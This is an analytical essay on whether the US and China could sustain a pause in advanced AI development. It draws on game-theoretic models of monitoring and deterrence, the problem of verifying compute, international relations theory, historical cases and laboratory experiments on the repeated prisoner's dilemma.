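*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this danger. A leader and a follower agree to pause development of more capable AI, but either could secretly continue. Each side pays to monitor the other and can restart its own program if it catches the other cheating. The response window is the time it has to restart before the other's secret advance succeeds.

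In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins. A follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader's response window is therefore 12 months if it can restart at once, or ten months if restarting takes two.

The window then shrinks, even if both sides comply. They stop advancing their models but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. Since quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, a secret program that starts two years into the pause does its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. The leader's models haven't advanced, so the follower catches up sooner, in 5.74 months. That is more than a quarter of the original time because extra chips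 don't speed up the absorption of the leader's ideas.

### The price of deterrence

How much monitoring a pause needs depends on the payoffs. Gan sets them at T = 3.2 for advancing unanswered, R = 2.5 for a pause by both, P = 1 for an open race and S = 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If the rival discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts and the cheater gets P. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret advance, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

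R ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))P + e^(−mw)T.

The chance of discovery must therefore be at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction that sets the minimum δ under grim trigger. Here it is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Equivalently, mw must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, this requires 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, a secret program would run for an average of 31 months before anyone found it.

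Monitoring that produces m findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m points. Pausing is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will monitor at a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
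| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1 point, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation is supportable only until month 18.9, when the window reaches its critical length. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8. (Soon after that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.) If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never cooperate. Even before month 18.9, racing by both sides is also an equilibrium.

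A government might also object that 32 percent is too low to be safe. It is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Limiting that rival's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

These dates depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth rate of compute. The payoffs depend on how much each country values survival and strategic control, and Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide those values. Gan also assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader is the one who cheats. If that window also shrinks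 as compute grows, the last date could change to month 12.4.

Other changes matter as much. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months, or if compute doubles every three months. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the pause would never start at the original monitoring cost. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would instead extend cooperation to month 25.5, because it makes the pause more valuable. The window shrinks in every version where compute grows, unless the window is fixed by assumption, so that result depends much less on the assumptions than the dates do. The window should shrink more slowly if the pause also limits the installation of new chips.

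Gan's weakest assumption may be that a rival wins by catching up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would be overtaken for a while but would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. So the breakout succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan also leaves out false alarms by assuming that every finding is true and that both sides learn of it.

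### What each side can see in 2026

Washington and Beijing can observe hardware better than anything else. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Hiding the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one place would be difficult, but the study does not rule it out.

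Electricity use helps reveal large sites. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and only about 500 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, by a 2023 estimate. A state could still hide a site's power supply by generating its own electricity, since some naval reactors produce enough. Spies, whistleblowers and intercepted communications reveal some of what electricity monitoring misses.

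Each country has its own blind spots. Smuggled chips leave few of the financial and supply records that investigators normally follow, which is mainly a problem for Washington because of American export controls. China's effort to make its own chips could add to the problem. Beijing has less reason to worry about smuggling, but neither country can inspect the other's military data centers or classified research. Barnett notes that even a state with no secret program would have trouble proving that it has none.

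Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Training a model leaves a pattern in the power the chips draw, and a probe clamped to a chip's power cables can detect it with 97 percent accuracy, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). A rival is unlikely to get close enough to attach one. A meter for the whole facility gives a weaker signal, and other work with a similar rhythm can be mistaken for training, the kind of false alarm that starts a cycle of retaliation between tit-for-tat players.

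Advances in research methods are even harder to observe, and they gradually make hardware a less reliable sign of a rival's capabilities. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, and a site of that size is easier to hide. Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring stays constant throughout the pause, but if research on methods continued, that cost would probably rise and the response window shrink.

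Automated self-improvement may be the hardest activity to monitor. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so an AI system that could do AI research might make rapid progress without another large training run. Deleting such a model would not reassure a rival. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and Barnett sees no reliable way for a state to prove that it has destroyed every copy.

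## Does the theory describe how states behave?

Axelrod's programs could only play the game he gave them, whereas governments can also bargain, threaten and go to war. In the 1980s, political scientists called neoliberal institutionalists argued that repeated games still explain much of what states do. Like their main opponents, the realists, they assumed that states look after their own interests and that no authority above states can enforce a promise. Realists concluded that rivals would seldom cooperate when either could gain by cheating. Neoliberal institutionalists answered that states meet again and again, so the threat of retaliation can deter some cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Two hostile states can leave each other's satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it shoots down the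 other's.

The United States led the creation of the main trade and monetary arrangements after the Second World War, and many scholars expected them to decay as American dominance declined. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that they could survive because other governments also found them useful. The journal *World Politics* took up the wider question of cooperation between states in a 1985 issue, later published as the book *Cooperation under Anarchy*. In the issue's introduction, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) traced success and failure to three conditions and argued that governments can deliberately change all of them. Axelrod and Keohane weighed the same three conditions in the closing article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*.

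### The three conditions

Mutuality of interests is the extent to which both sides gain by cooperating rather than fighting. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when a state gains little by exploiting the other side, loses little by being exploited, and does much worse under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. Axelrod and Keohane added that leaders act on the payoffs they perceive. In 1914, European leaders who expected a short war that favored the attacker saw less reason for restraint than the real payoffs gave them.

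Axelrod and Keohane identified four conditions that governments need for the shadow of the future to support cooperation: long time horizons, stakes that stay roughly regular from one round to the next, reliable information about what others have done, and quick access to that information.

The number of players matters because retaliation is harder to organize in a larger group. With only two rivals, each knows whom to punish, but members of a larger group have to identify the cheater, find a punishment that doesn't also hurt everyone else, and find someone willing to accept the losses from carrying it out.

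Axelrod and Keohane expected the theory to work better for trade than for military affairs. In trade, one side usually can't eliminate the other or change the game with a single move, so the victim of cheating can nearly always retaliate. In military affairs, a successful surprise attack may destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. They were writing about war, but an AI breakout would create the same problem.

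### What institutions add

Keohane's "regimes" are sets of rules, norms and procedures that governments accept on some subject. A regime can help states cooperate even if it can't punish anyone. It can provide information through regular reports or inspections, so that states misread fewer of each other's moves, and it can define in advance what counts as a defection.

Regimes also link several issues, which can make restraint possible where it would otherwise fail. Suppose AI restraint has the standard payoffs, so that grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5. The same two states also trade, with the same payoffs except that cheating alone yields 3.5 instead of 5, so trade cooperation needs a δ of only 0.2. If cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both, a state that cheats does best to cheat on both at once. It gains 2.5 points now but loses 4 in every later round, which leaves it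 worse off at any δ above about 0.38. At δ = 0.45, AI restraint would fail alone but survive if linked to trade.

However, linking AI to trade means that a false alarm about a data center could make the trade relationship collapse too. Linkage also does little to deter a state that expects its lead in AI to let it dictate the terms of trade afterward.

### Truces in the trenches

In the best-known historical case, opposing soldiers on quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War avoided killing each other for weeks at a time, often against orders. The sociologist Tony Ashworth used diaries, letters and memoirs from British units to estimate, in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), that this "live and let live" occurred in about a third of the periods that units spent in the line. Axelrod devoted a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* to it.

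In Axelrod's account, the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Killing enemy troops would help if a battle came later, so each side was better off shooting whatever the other did. But both sides preferred quiet to a constant exchange of fire. The same small units faced each other long enough for retaliation to matter. Snipers showed their skill by repeatedly hitting the same spot on a wall, and gunners shelled the same place at the same hour so that the enemy could keep clear. If one side broke the truce, the other might fire back two or three times as much. Units leaving the line explained the local arrangements to their replacements.

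The truces broke down when headquarters ordered frequent raids on enemy trenches. Gunners could aim to miss, but a raiding party was expected to bring back prisoners or suffer casualties, so commanders could tell whether it had fought. The raids provoked retaliation, and neither side could restore the quiet. Their collapse is good evidence that the truces depended on what each side expected the other to do next, and not simply on goodwill.

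The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned whether the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma. In *Methodology as Ideology* (2008), he pointed out that a soldier who shot at the enemy put himself in danger for little immediate gain. If holding fire was already the safer choice, that could explain the soldiers' restraint without the shadow of the future. The heavy retaliation suggests that they thought threats were necessary, but it doesn't show how strongly they were tempted to shoot.

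Even if Axelrod described the game correctly, the soldiers had two advantages that AI rivals may lack. They heard a violation as soon as it happened, and no single violation could win the war or stop the other side from retaliating. The truces are also weak evidence about states, because the soldiers' governments went on fighting.

### Reciprocity between great powers

Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, studied governments directly. They examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989 with three sets of events data, in which coders list what countries did to each other and score each act from hostile to friendly. They then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each country's behavior from its own past behavior and that of the others. A simple version for two countries would be

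A's conduct now = (inertia × A's last conduct) + (reciprocity × B's last conduct) + whatever the past doesn't explain.

If the first number is large and the second is zero, A's officials are following routine and ignoring B. If the second is positive, A tends to reciprocate both friendliness and hostility. With three countries, the method can also detect triangular responses, such as a change in Soviet conduct toward China after an American move.

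Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among all three powers, but also considerable inertia. Relations improved "two steps forward, one step back". They also traced six attempts to break out of hostility, including Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985. *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman 1991), a follow-up article, corrected for errors in earlier statistical work and again found a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. The three relationships affected one another unequally.

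Two states that answer every insult with an insult are reciprocating in this sense, but they are not cooperating. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied the method to 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly all those in sustained conflict, but reciprocity did not predict whether relations would improve. They concluded that a lasting increase in cooperation required reciprocity between the two states, a response to American actions, or both, but that these did not guarantee it.

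States also tolerate many hostile acts. *The Limits of Reciprocity* estimates how hostile an act had to be before each superpower stopped accommodating it. Its data on their conduct toward each other cover 1948 to 1991. Both superpowers sometimes accommodated hostile acts, especially from countries that had cooperated with them before, but the United States did so far more. It tolerated Soviet hostility for long periods in which the Soviet Union was less forgiving in return. The American behavior looks more like generous than strict tit-for-tat, though the generosity was one-sided.

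Such leniency need not prevent cooperation. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (Goldstein 1995) models American-Chinese relations using the results of *Three-Way Street*. In the model, states can move by degrees toward cooperation or conflict and may respond only partly to each other's moves. This limited reciprocity was enough to make cooperation possible under a range of payoffs, including those of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

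Events data record only public acts, which is their main weakness. A secret weapons program doesn't appear in them until somebody exposes it, so they are least informative about the kind of defection that matters most in AI. They also can't show what a government would have done if it had not feared retaliation. *Reciprocity in International Relations* notes that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time may also share a long past. Old grievances could therefore hide the effect of the shadow of the future, making the theory harder to test.

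### Do states care more about getting ahead?

The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave the main realist reply in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state may turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more, because the rival could later use the difference against it. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is the rival's, and k measures how much it minds being behind.

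With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, defecting alone becomes worth 5 + 5k and cooperating alone −5k, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection are still worth 3 and 1. Grim trigger then requires a δ of at least (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k), which rises from 0.5 when k is 0 to 0.78 when k is 1 and 0.93 when k is 5. Concern about relative losses therefore makes equal restraint harder to sustain, but rules it out only when relative position is all that matters.

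Unequal deals are more fragile. If mutual cooperation gave A 3 points and B 4, A's utility would be 3 − k, compared with 1 for mutual defection. If k were above 2, A would reject the deal however patient it was.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this depends heavily on there being only two states. Suppose a third state, C, stays at 1 point while A and B make the same unequal deal. If A compares its 3 points with the average of the other two, now 2.5, it is ahead, so it gains from the deal at any k. With many rivals, a state that refuses every slightly unfavorable bargain falls behind those that accept them. But this argument gives little reason for optimism about AI as long as Washington and Beijing see each other as the only rival that matters.

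Robert Powell, also in 1991, asked why states would care about relative gains. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but one that gains more from cooperation today may be able to attack profitably tomorrow. If war is too destructive to be worth fighting, unequal gains pose no danger and the states can cooperate. If an attack could be worthwhile, the same states behave as though they cared about relative gains. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which favors cooperation. A government that thought AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, or let its rival coerce it without a war, would again worry about relative gains, as Grieco described.

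Fearon argues that a state fears relative losses because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit a stronger position later. Tit-for-tat may not solve this, because it relies on retaliation, which a shift in power can weaken. Such shifts can also cause war. Even so, the two sides could cooperate if they divided the gains in a way that left their relative power unchanged, and Grieco's side of the debate had not explained why they couldn't do this. Fearon also found little evidence that fear of later coercion drove Grieco's main case, the trade talks between the United States and the European Community. The negotiators bargained hard for advantage, but hard bargaining is common even between friends.

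### A long future makes for hard bargaining

Fearon argues, against the neoliberal institutionalists, that states seldom have only one way to cooperate. Before states can enforce a deal, they have to choose one, and they usually disagree about which. A long shadow of the future makes any deal easier to enforce, but it also makes the choice of deal matter more.

In Fearon's model, two states can settle on either of two deals. State 1 gets x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, while state 2 gets 1 − x and 1 − y. Until one of them gives way, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with grim trigger as the threat. Each state discounts the future at a rate r, which corresponds to a yearly δ of e^(−r). If there is any delay at all, its average length is

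(x − y) / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))).

Fearon's example sets x = 1, y = 0 and both costs at 5, so each state's gain over having no deal is 20 percent larger under its preferred deal than under the other one. The second row below uses his discount rate of 10 percent, and the other rows come from the same formula. The figures are for the equilibrium with the most delay.

| Discount rate (r) | Yearly δ | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
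| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.82 | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 10 years | 10% |

A patient state holds out for a better deal because it expects to benefit from that deal for a long time and loses little by waiting. A state also has more reason to hold out when it expects an agreement to last longer. But if both sides think they could never enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Studies of actual negotiations may therefore understate the problem of cheating, because they leave out issues on which fear of cheating kept states from negotiating.

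Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. American and Soviet leaders expected to face each other for decades, which should have favored an end to the arms race. They kept building weapons, partly because the Soviet Union refused inspections and the United States had no other good way to check for cheating. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also argued in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". The arms race was costly, but Dulles expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

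The agreements that followed fit the model fairly well. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, each side could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests and resume its own. Reconnaissance satellites then allowed each side to check compliance with limits on missiles. In the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, the hardest questions were which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

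The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Fearon had no direct measure of how much leaders discounted the future. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, by contrast, concluded from the same period that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon's model also allows only two deals. When states can propose compromises, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. Keohane's regimes may also help states reach agreement by letting them trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Fearon suggested that past agreements can point negotiators toward an obvious solution.

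Rivals who restrain themselves tacitly don't need to write a treaty, but they still need to settle on the same limit. "A human decides" is a natural line for military uses of AI, and roughly the one Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. A cap on training has no such obvious level, and both sides have reasons to delay one that are similar to Dulles's. An early cap would preserve the American lead, so China has a reason to wait until it has caught up, and Washington has a reason to wait if it expects export controls to widen the gap.

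### Does the AI rivalry meet the conditions?

The rivalry comes closest to meeting the condition on the number of players. Two governments lead the field, and each knows whom to punish for a breach, although each also has to control several competing companies. The drawback is that relative losses matter most in a contest between two.

The two governments' interests are only partly mutual. Both want to avoid accidents and misinterpreted alarms, and the incident channel serves that interest. Neither has shown that it would prefer mutual restraint on development to a race it might win. By Jervis's standards the payoffs look unfavorable, because a state that held back alone might lose a great deal.

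The shadow of the future is long for the relationship as a whole, since Washington and Beijing expect to deal with each other over trade, Taiwan and military contacts for decades. For AI itself, only one of Axelrod and Keohane's four supports, good information, is reasonably strong, and only in part. Information about large data centers is fairly good, but information about research is poor. News of a secret advance could arrive too late, and the stakes may rise sharply from one year to the next if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The two governments' time horizons in AI depend on whether they believe the competition will continue or that one of them could soon win it.

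## When do people in experiments cooperate?

When players are patient enough, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and theory doesn't determine which one they will reach. In experiments, many people defect even when cooperation is an equilibrium, though economists have often assumed they would cooperate because both sides earn more that way. A better predictor of cooperation is how confident a player has to be that the other side will cooperate before it is worth the risk.

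### How much confidence cooperation requires

The equilibrium condition for grim trigger, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), does not include S, the payoff for cooperating while the rival defects. The condition applies to a player who is certain that the rival is using grim trigger and so will not defect first. A player who is less certain also has to consider S.

Suppose a player is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and expects the rival to play one of the two. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.75, the player's totals are as follows.

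| Player's strategy | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Grim trigger and constant defection are each the best reply to themselves, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Grim trigger earns 4 points more than constant defection if the rival also uses it, and 1 point less if the rival always defects. If the rival uses grim trigger with probability p, the player should use it too when 4p ≥ 1 − p, which means p is at least 20 percent.

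The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Against grim trigger, a cooperator gets R − P more than mutual defection would yield in every round, which adds up to (R − P)/(1 − δ), but gives up the extra T − P that a cheater would collect in the first round. Against a constant defector, a cooperator loses P − S once. The minimum belief that makes grim trigger worth playing is therefore

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P)].

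If δ is below the equilibrium threshold, defecting pays more even against grim trigger, so no belief is high enough.

Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger does at least as well as constant defection when the rival is equally likely to play either. The possible gain must then be at least as large as the possible loss:

(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P) ≥ P − S.

Moving T − P to the right gives (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, and solving for δ gives

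δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

With the standard payoffs this is 3/5, or 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the equilibrium threshold.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988, but their general definition covers only finite games. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) adapted the idea to the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper compared constant defection with grim trigger because no cooperative strategy does better than grim trigger against a constant defector. Tit-for-tat does equally well, so it gives the same threshold. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derived the same threshold from a set of axioms.

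### When holding back alone is ruinous

Lowering S does not change the equilibrium threshold but makes cooperation much riskier. In the table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 throughout.

| S | Equilibrium threshold for δ | Risk-dominance threshold for δ | Required belief at δ = 0.75 | Required belief at δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 6% |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 73% | 41% |
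| −100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 96% | 86% |

Two governments that prefer mutual restraint to a race and could punish a breach can still end up racing, even if neither would cheat if it were certain that the other would hold back. If S is −100 and δ is 0.75, restraint is still an equilibrium, but a government needs to be 96 percent sure that its rival will hold back. A government that is only 90 percent sure will race, and its rival may reason the same way.

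In AI, how bad S is depends on the kind of restraint. A state that only delays deployment may lose little, while one that refuses to automate its AI research could fall far behind. If leaders think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, S may be so low that no realistic assessment of the rival would justify restraint.

Greater patience lowers the required belief. At δ = 0.99, it falls to 34 percent for S = −100. However, the formula assumes that the side that held back suffers the loss only once and can then defend itself well enough to get P in every later round.

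### What players did

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) is the most direct test of these predictions. Dal Bó and Fréchette recruited 266 New York University undergraduates for 18 sessions, and kept δ and the payoffs fixed within each session. After every round, a computer continued the game with probability δ, which was either 0.5 or 0.75. When a game ended, the computer randomly paired the students again. Each student played between 23 and 77 games. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. Students earned $25.95 on average.

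| δ | R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Required belief | Cooperation in first rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | None is enough | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six treatments, but its rate in those five ranged from 19 to 85 percent. The rate was lowest in the two where cooperation was not risk dominant. The required belief also correctly ranks two treatments that the equilibrium threshold ranks wrongly. People cooperated more with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where they needed less confidence in their partners, than with R = 48 and δ = 0.5, even though δ exceeds the equilibrium threshold by only 0.35 in the first treatment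 and by 0.42 in the second.

Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, cooperation was risk dominant, but most students defected. When Dal Bó and Fréchette simulated 1,000 games using a model of how the students learned, cooperation in that treatment stayed at around 40 percent. Only the most favorable treatment, with R = 48 and δ = 0.75, produced high cooperation in every session.

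*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) is a survey that pools data from 15 papers, with 32 treatments, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. It includes only games in which players could see each other's moves. By the seventh game, people cooperated in 14 percent of first rounds when cooperation was not an equilibrium and 49 percent when it was. They cooperated in 16 percent when cooperation was not risk dominant and 56 percent when it was. Almost three-quarters of the participants came from studies that Dal Bó or Fréchette had coauthored, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

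Four of the pooled treatments had δ = 0.75 and, after rescaling, payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. They differed only in S.

| S | Required belief | Cooperation in the first round of the seventh game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11% | 59% |
| 0 | 20% | 54% |
| −1 | 33% | 40% |
| −15 | 80% | 0% |

The zero comes from an experiment by Blonski and colleagues. They found more generally that when their stricter threshold and the equilibrium threshold gave different predictions, cooperation followed the stricter one. But only 20 people played the treatment with S = −15, and different teams ran the four treatments, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the result.

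*Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres 2024) avoided that problem by varying S within one laboratory. The payoffs for 132 students in Potsdam were again equivalent to T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, with S equal to −1 for some and −15 for others. Among students who could not talk to their partners, first-round cooperation was 51 percent when S was −1 and 22 percent when it was −15.

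Andres also asked the students how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the last of five games, the average answer was 41 percent with the milder payoff and 16 percent with the harsher one. A worse S therefore made players less confident that their partners would cooperate, presumably because they expected their partners to be afraid too. It also raised the confidence they needed before cooperating themselves.

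### How much of the problem is doubt?

If doubt about the partner is what stops people from cooperating, they should follow the equilibrium threshold without that doubt. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) tested this by having people play against a computer that they knew was using grim trigger. Their best choice was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below.

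First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. The survey's data predict a much weaker response to δ when people play each other, so doubt about what the other player will do explains a good deal of the difference.

It doesn't explain everything, since about a quarter of first moves at δ = 0.7 were still defections. Players also made outright mistakes. Over half cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points because the computer would never cooperate again. Others began by cooperating and defected later, possibly because they were trying to guess the last round. People with higher scores on a test of reasoning earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but they were more likely to defect late. A government with competent analysts might avoid the simplest errors and still be tempted to cheat when the timing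 seemed right.

### Experience and strategies

How people play their first games is a poor predictor of how they play later. In the 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began in the first ten rounds of a session with games that began after more than 110 rounds.

| Cooperation is | First-round cooperation, early games | First-round cooperation, later games |
| --- | --- | --- |
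| Not an equilibrium | 29% | 6% |
| An equilibrium but not risk dominant | 31% | 22% |
| Risk dominant | 47% | 71% |

In the pooled data, people learned slowly to respond to the shadow of the future. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

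Part of this learning is about other people. If a player's last partner had cooperated in the first round, the player was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was usually someone else. Players also cooperated more after a game that happened to last longer. Early luck can therefore lead two groups with the same incentives to behave differently.

People mostly use simple strategies. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports estimates. In the 2011 experiment, 92 percent of experienced players always defected when cooperation was not an equilibrium. In the most favorable treatment, none did, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy at 56 percent. So players punished defections, as the theory of repeated games requires, but many relied on tit-for-tat, whose threat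 to retaliate is usually not credible.

Researchers disagree about which strategies people use. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) agrees that people predictably cooperate above the threshold of Blonski and his colleagues, but argues that they use a strategy he calls Semi-Grim, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and choose at random if only one of them cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette replied that five simple, non-random strategies matched every move in 84 percent of cases, looking only at players with at least four games' experience and games that lasted more than one round. However, many of those games were short, and when both sides cooperate throughout, nobody can observe how either would have responded to a defection.

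### Does talking help?

A promise to cooperate doesn't change a player's best choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game a player who believes the promise may do best by cooperating too. Talk can therefore lead to cooperation without enforcement if it makes each side confident enough that the other will cooperate.

In half of Andres's sessions, partners could chat freely for a minute before each game. The beliefs below come from the last game, and the cooperation rates come from the first rounds of all five games.

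| S | Chat | Required belief | Average belief | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | No | 33% | 41% | 51% |
| −1 | Yes | 33% | 82% | 97% |
| −15 | No | 80% | 16% | 22% |
| −15 | Yes | 80% | 69% | 78% |

Chat raised cooperation at both values of S, but S still mattered. Among students who could talk, cooperation fell from 87 percent in the first game to 70 percent in the fifth when S was −15, while everyone cooperated in the last game when S was −1. Andres concludes that talking reduces doubt without eliminating it. He suggests predicting cooperation between players who have talked by assuming that each is about 90 percent sure the other will cooperate, instead of the 50 percent assumed in risk dominance.

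The effect was even greater in an experiment with larger groups. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2023) had people play a version of the game in which cooperation succeeded only if everyone in the group cooperated. In the first round, 50 percent of people in pairs cooperated, compared with only 3.5 percent in groups of four with the same payoffs. For cooperation to be worthwhile in a pair, a player had to think the other was at least 33 percent likely to cooperate. In a group of four, cooperation depended on three other people, so the threshold for each rose to 69 percent. When groups of four could chat before playing, first-round cooperation rose to 98.8 percent, and cooperation in later rounds rose from 0.6 to 80.6 percent.

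Boczoń and colleagues then lowered δ from 0.75 to 0.5, exactly the equilibrium threshold for their payoffs, so cooperating made sense only for a player who was certain the other would cooperate. Players still chatted, and 30 percent cooperated in the first round, but the cooperation rate in later rounds was only 4.4 percent. Chatting helped players choose the better of two equilibria, but it did not make up for a weak incentive to keep cooperating.

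A dialogue between Washington and Beijing could help in the same way if restraint is already in both governments' interest. But diplomats may find it harder to reassure each other than the students did. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who intends to defect may also want the other side to cooperate. In the first table of this section, a constant defector gets 8 points from a rival using grim trigger and only 4 from another defector, so it has good reason to promise restraint. The students mostly believed each other anyway, but intelligence agencies are expected to be more suspicious, and a government could gain far more by misleading a rival about AI than the few euros the students could gain.

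### What students can show about states

The players in these experiments were students playing for small sums, so the results may not apply to governments. That concern would be stronger if cooperation depended mainly on the players' personalities. The survey found no robust evidence that risk aversion, patience, altruism, gender or training in economics had a systematic effect when cooperation was an equilibrium. In one of the studies it covers, most players gave "earning the most points in the long run" as their main reason for cooperating. If incentives and beliefs about the partner matter more than character, they could plausibly affect officials too. The experimenters also set δ and the payoffs, so they could isolate the effect of each, which historians of the Cold War can't do.

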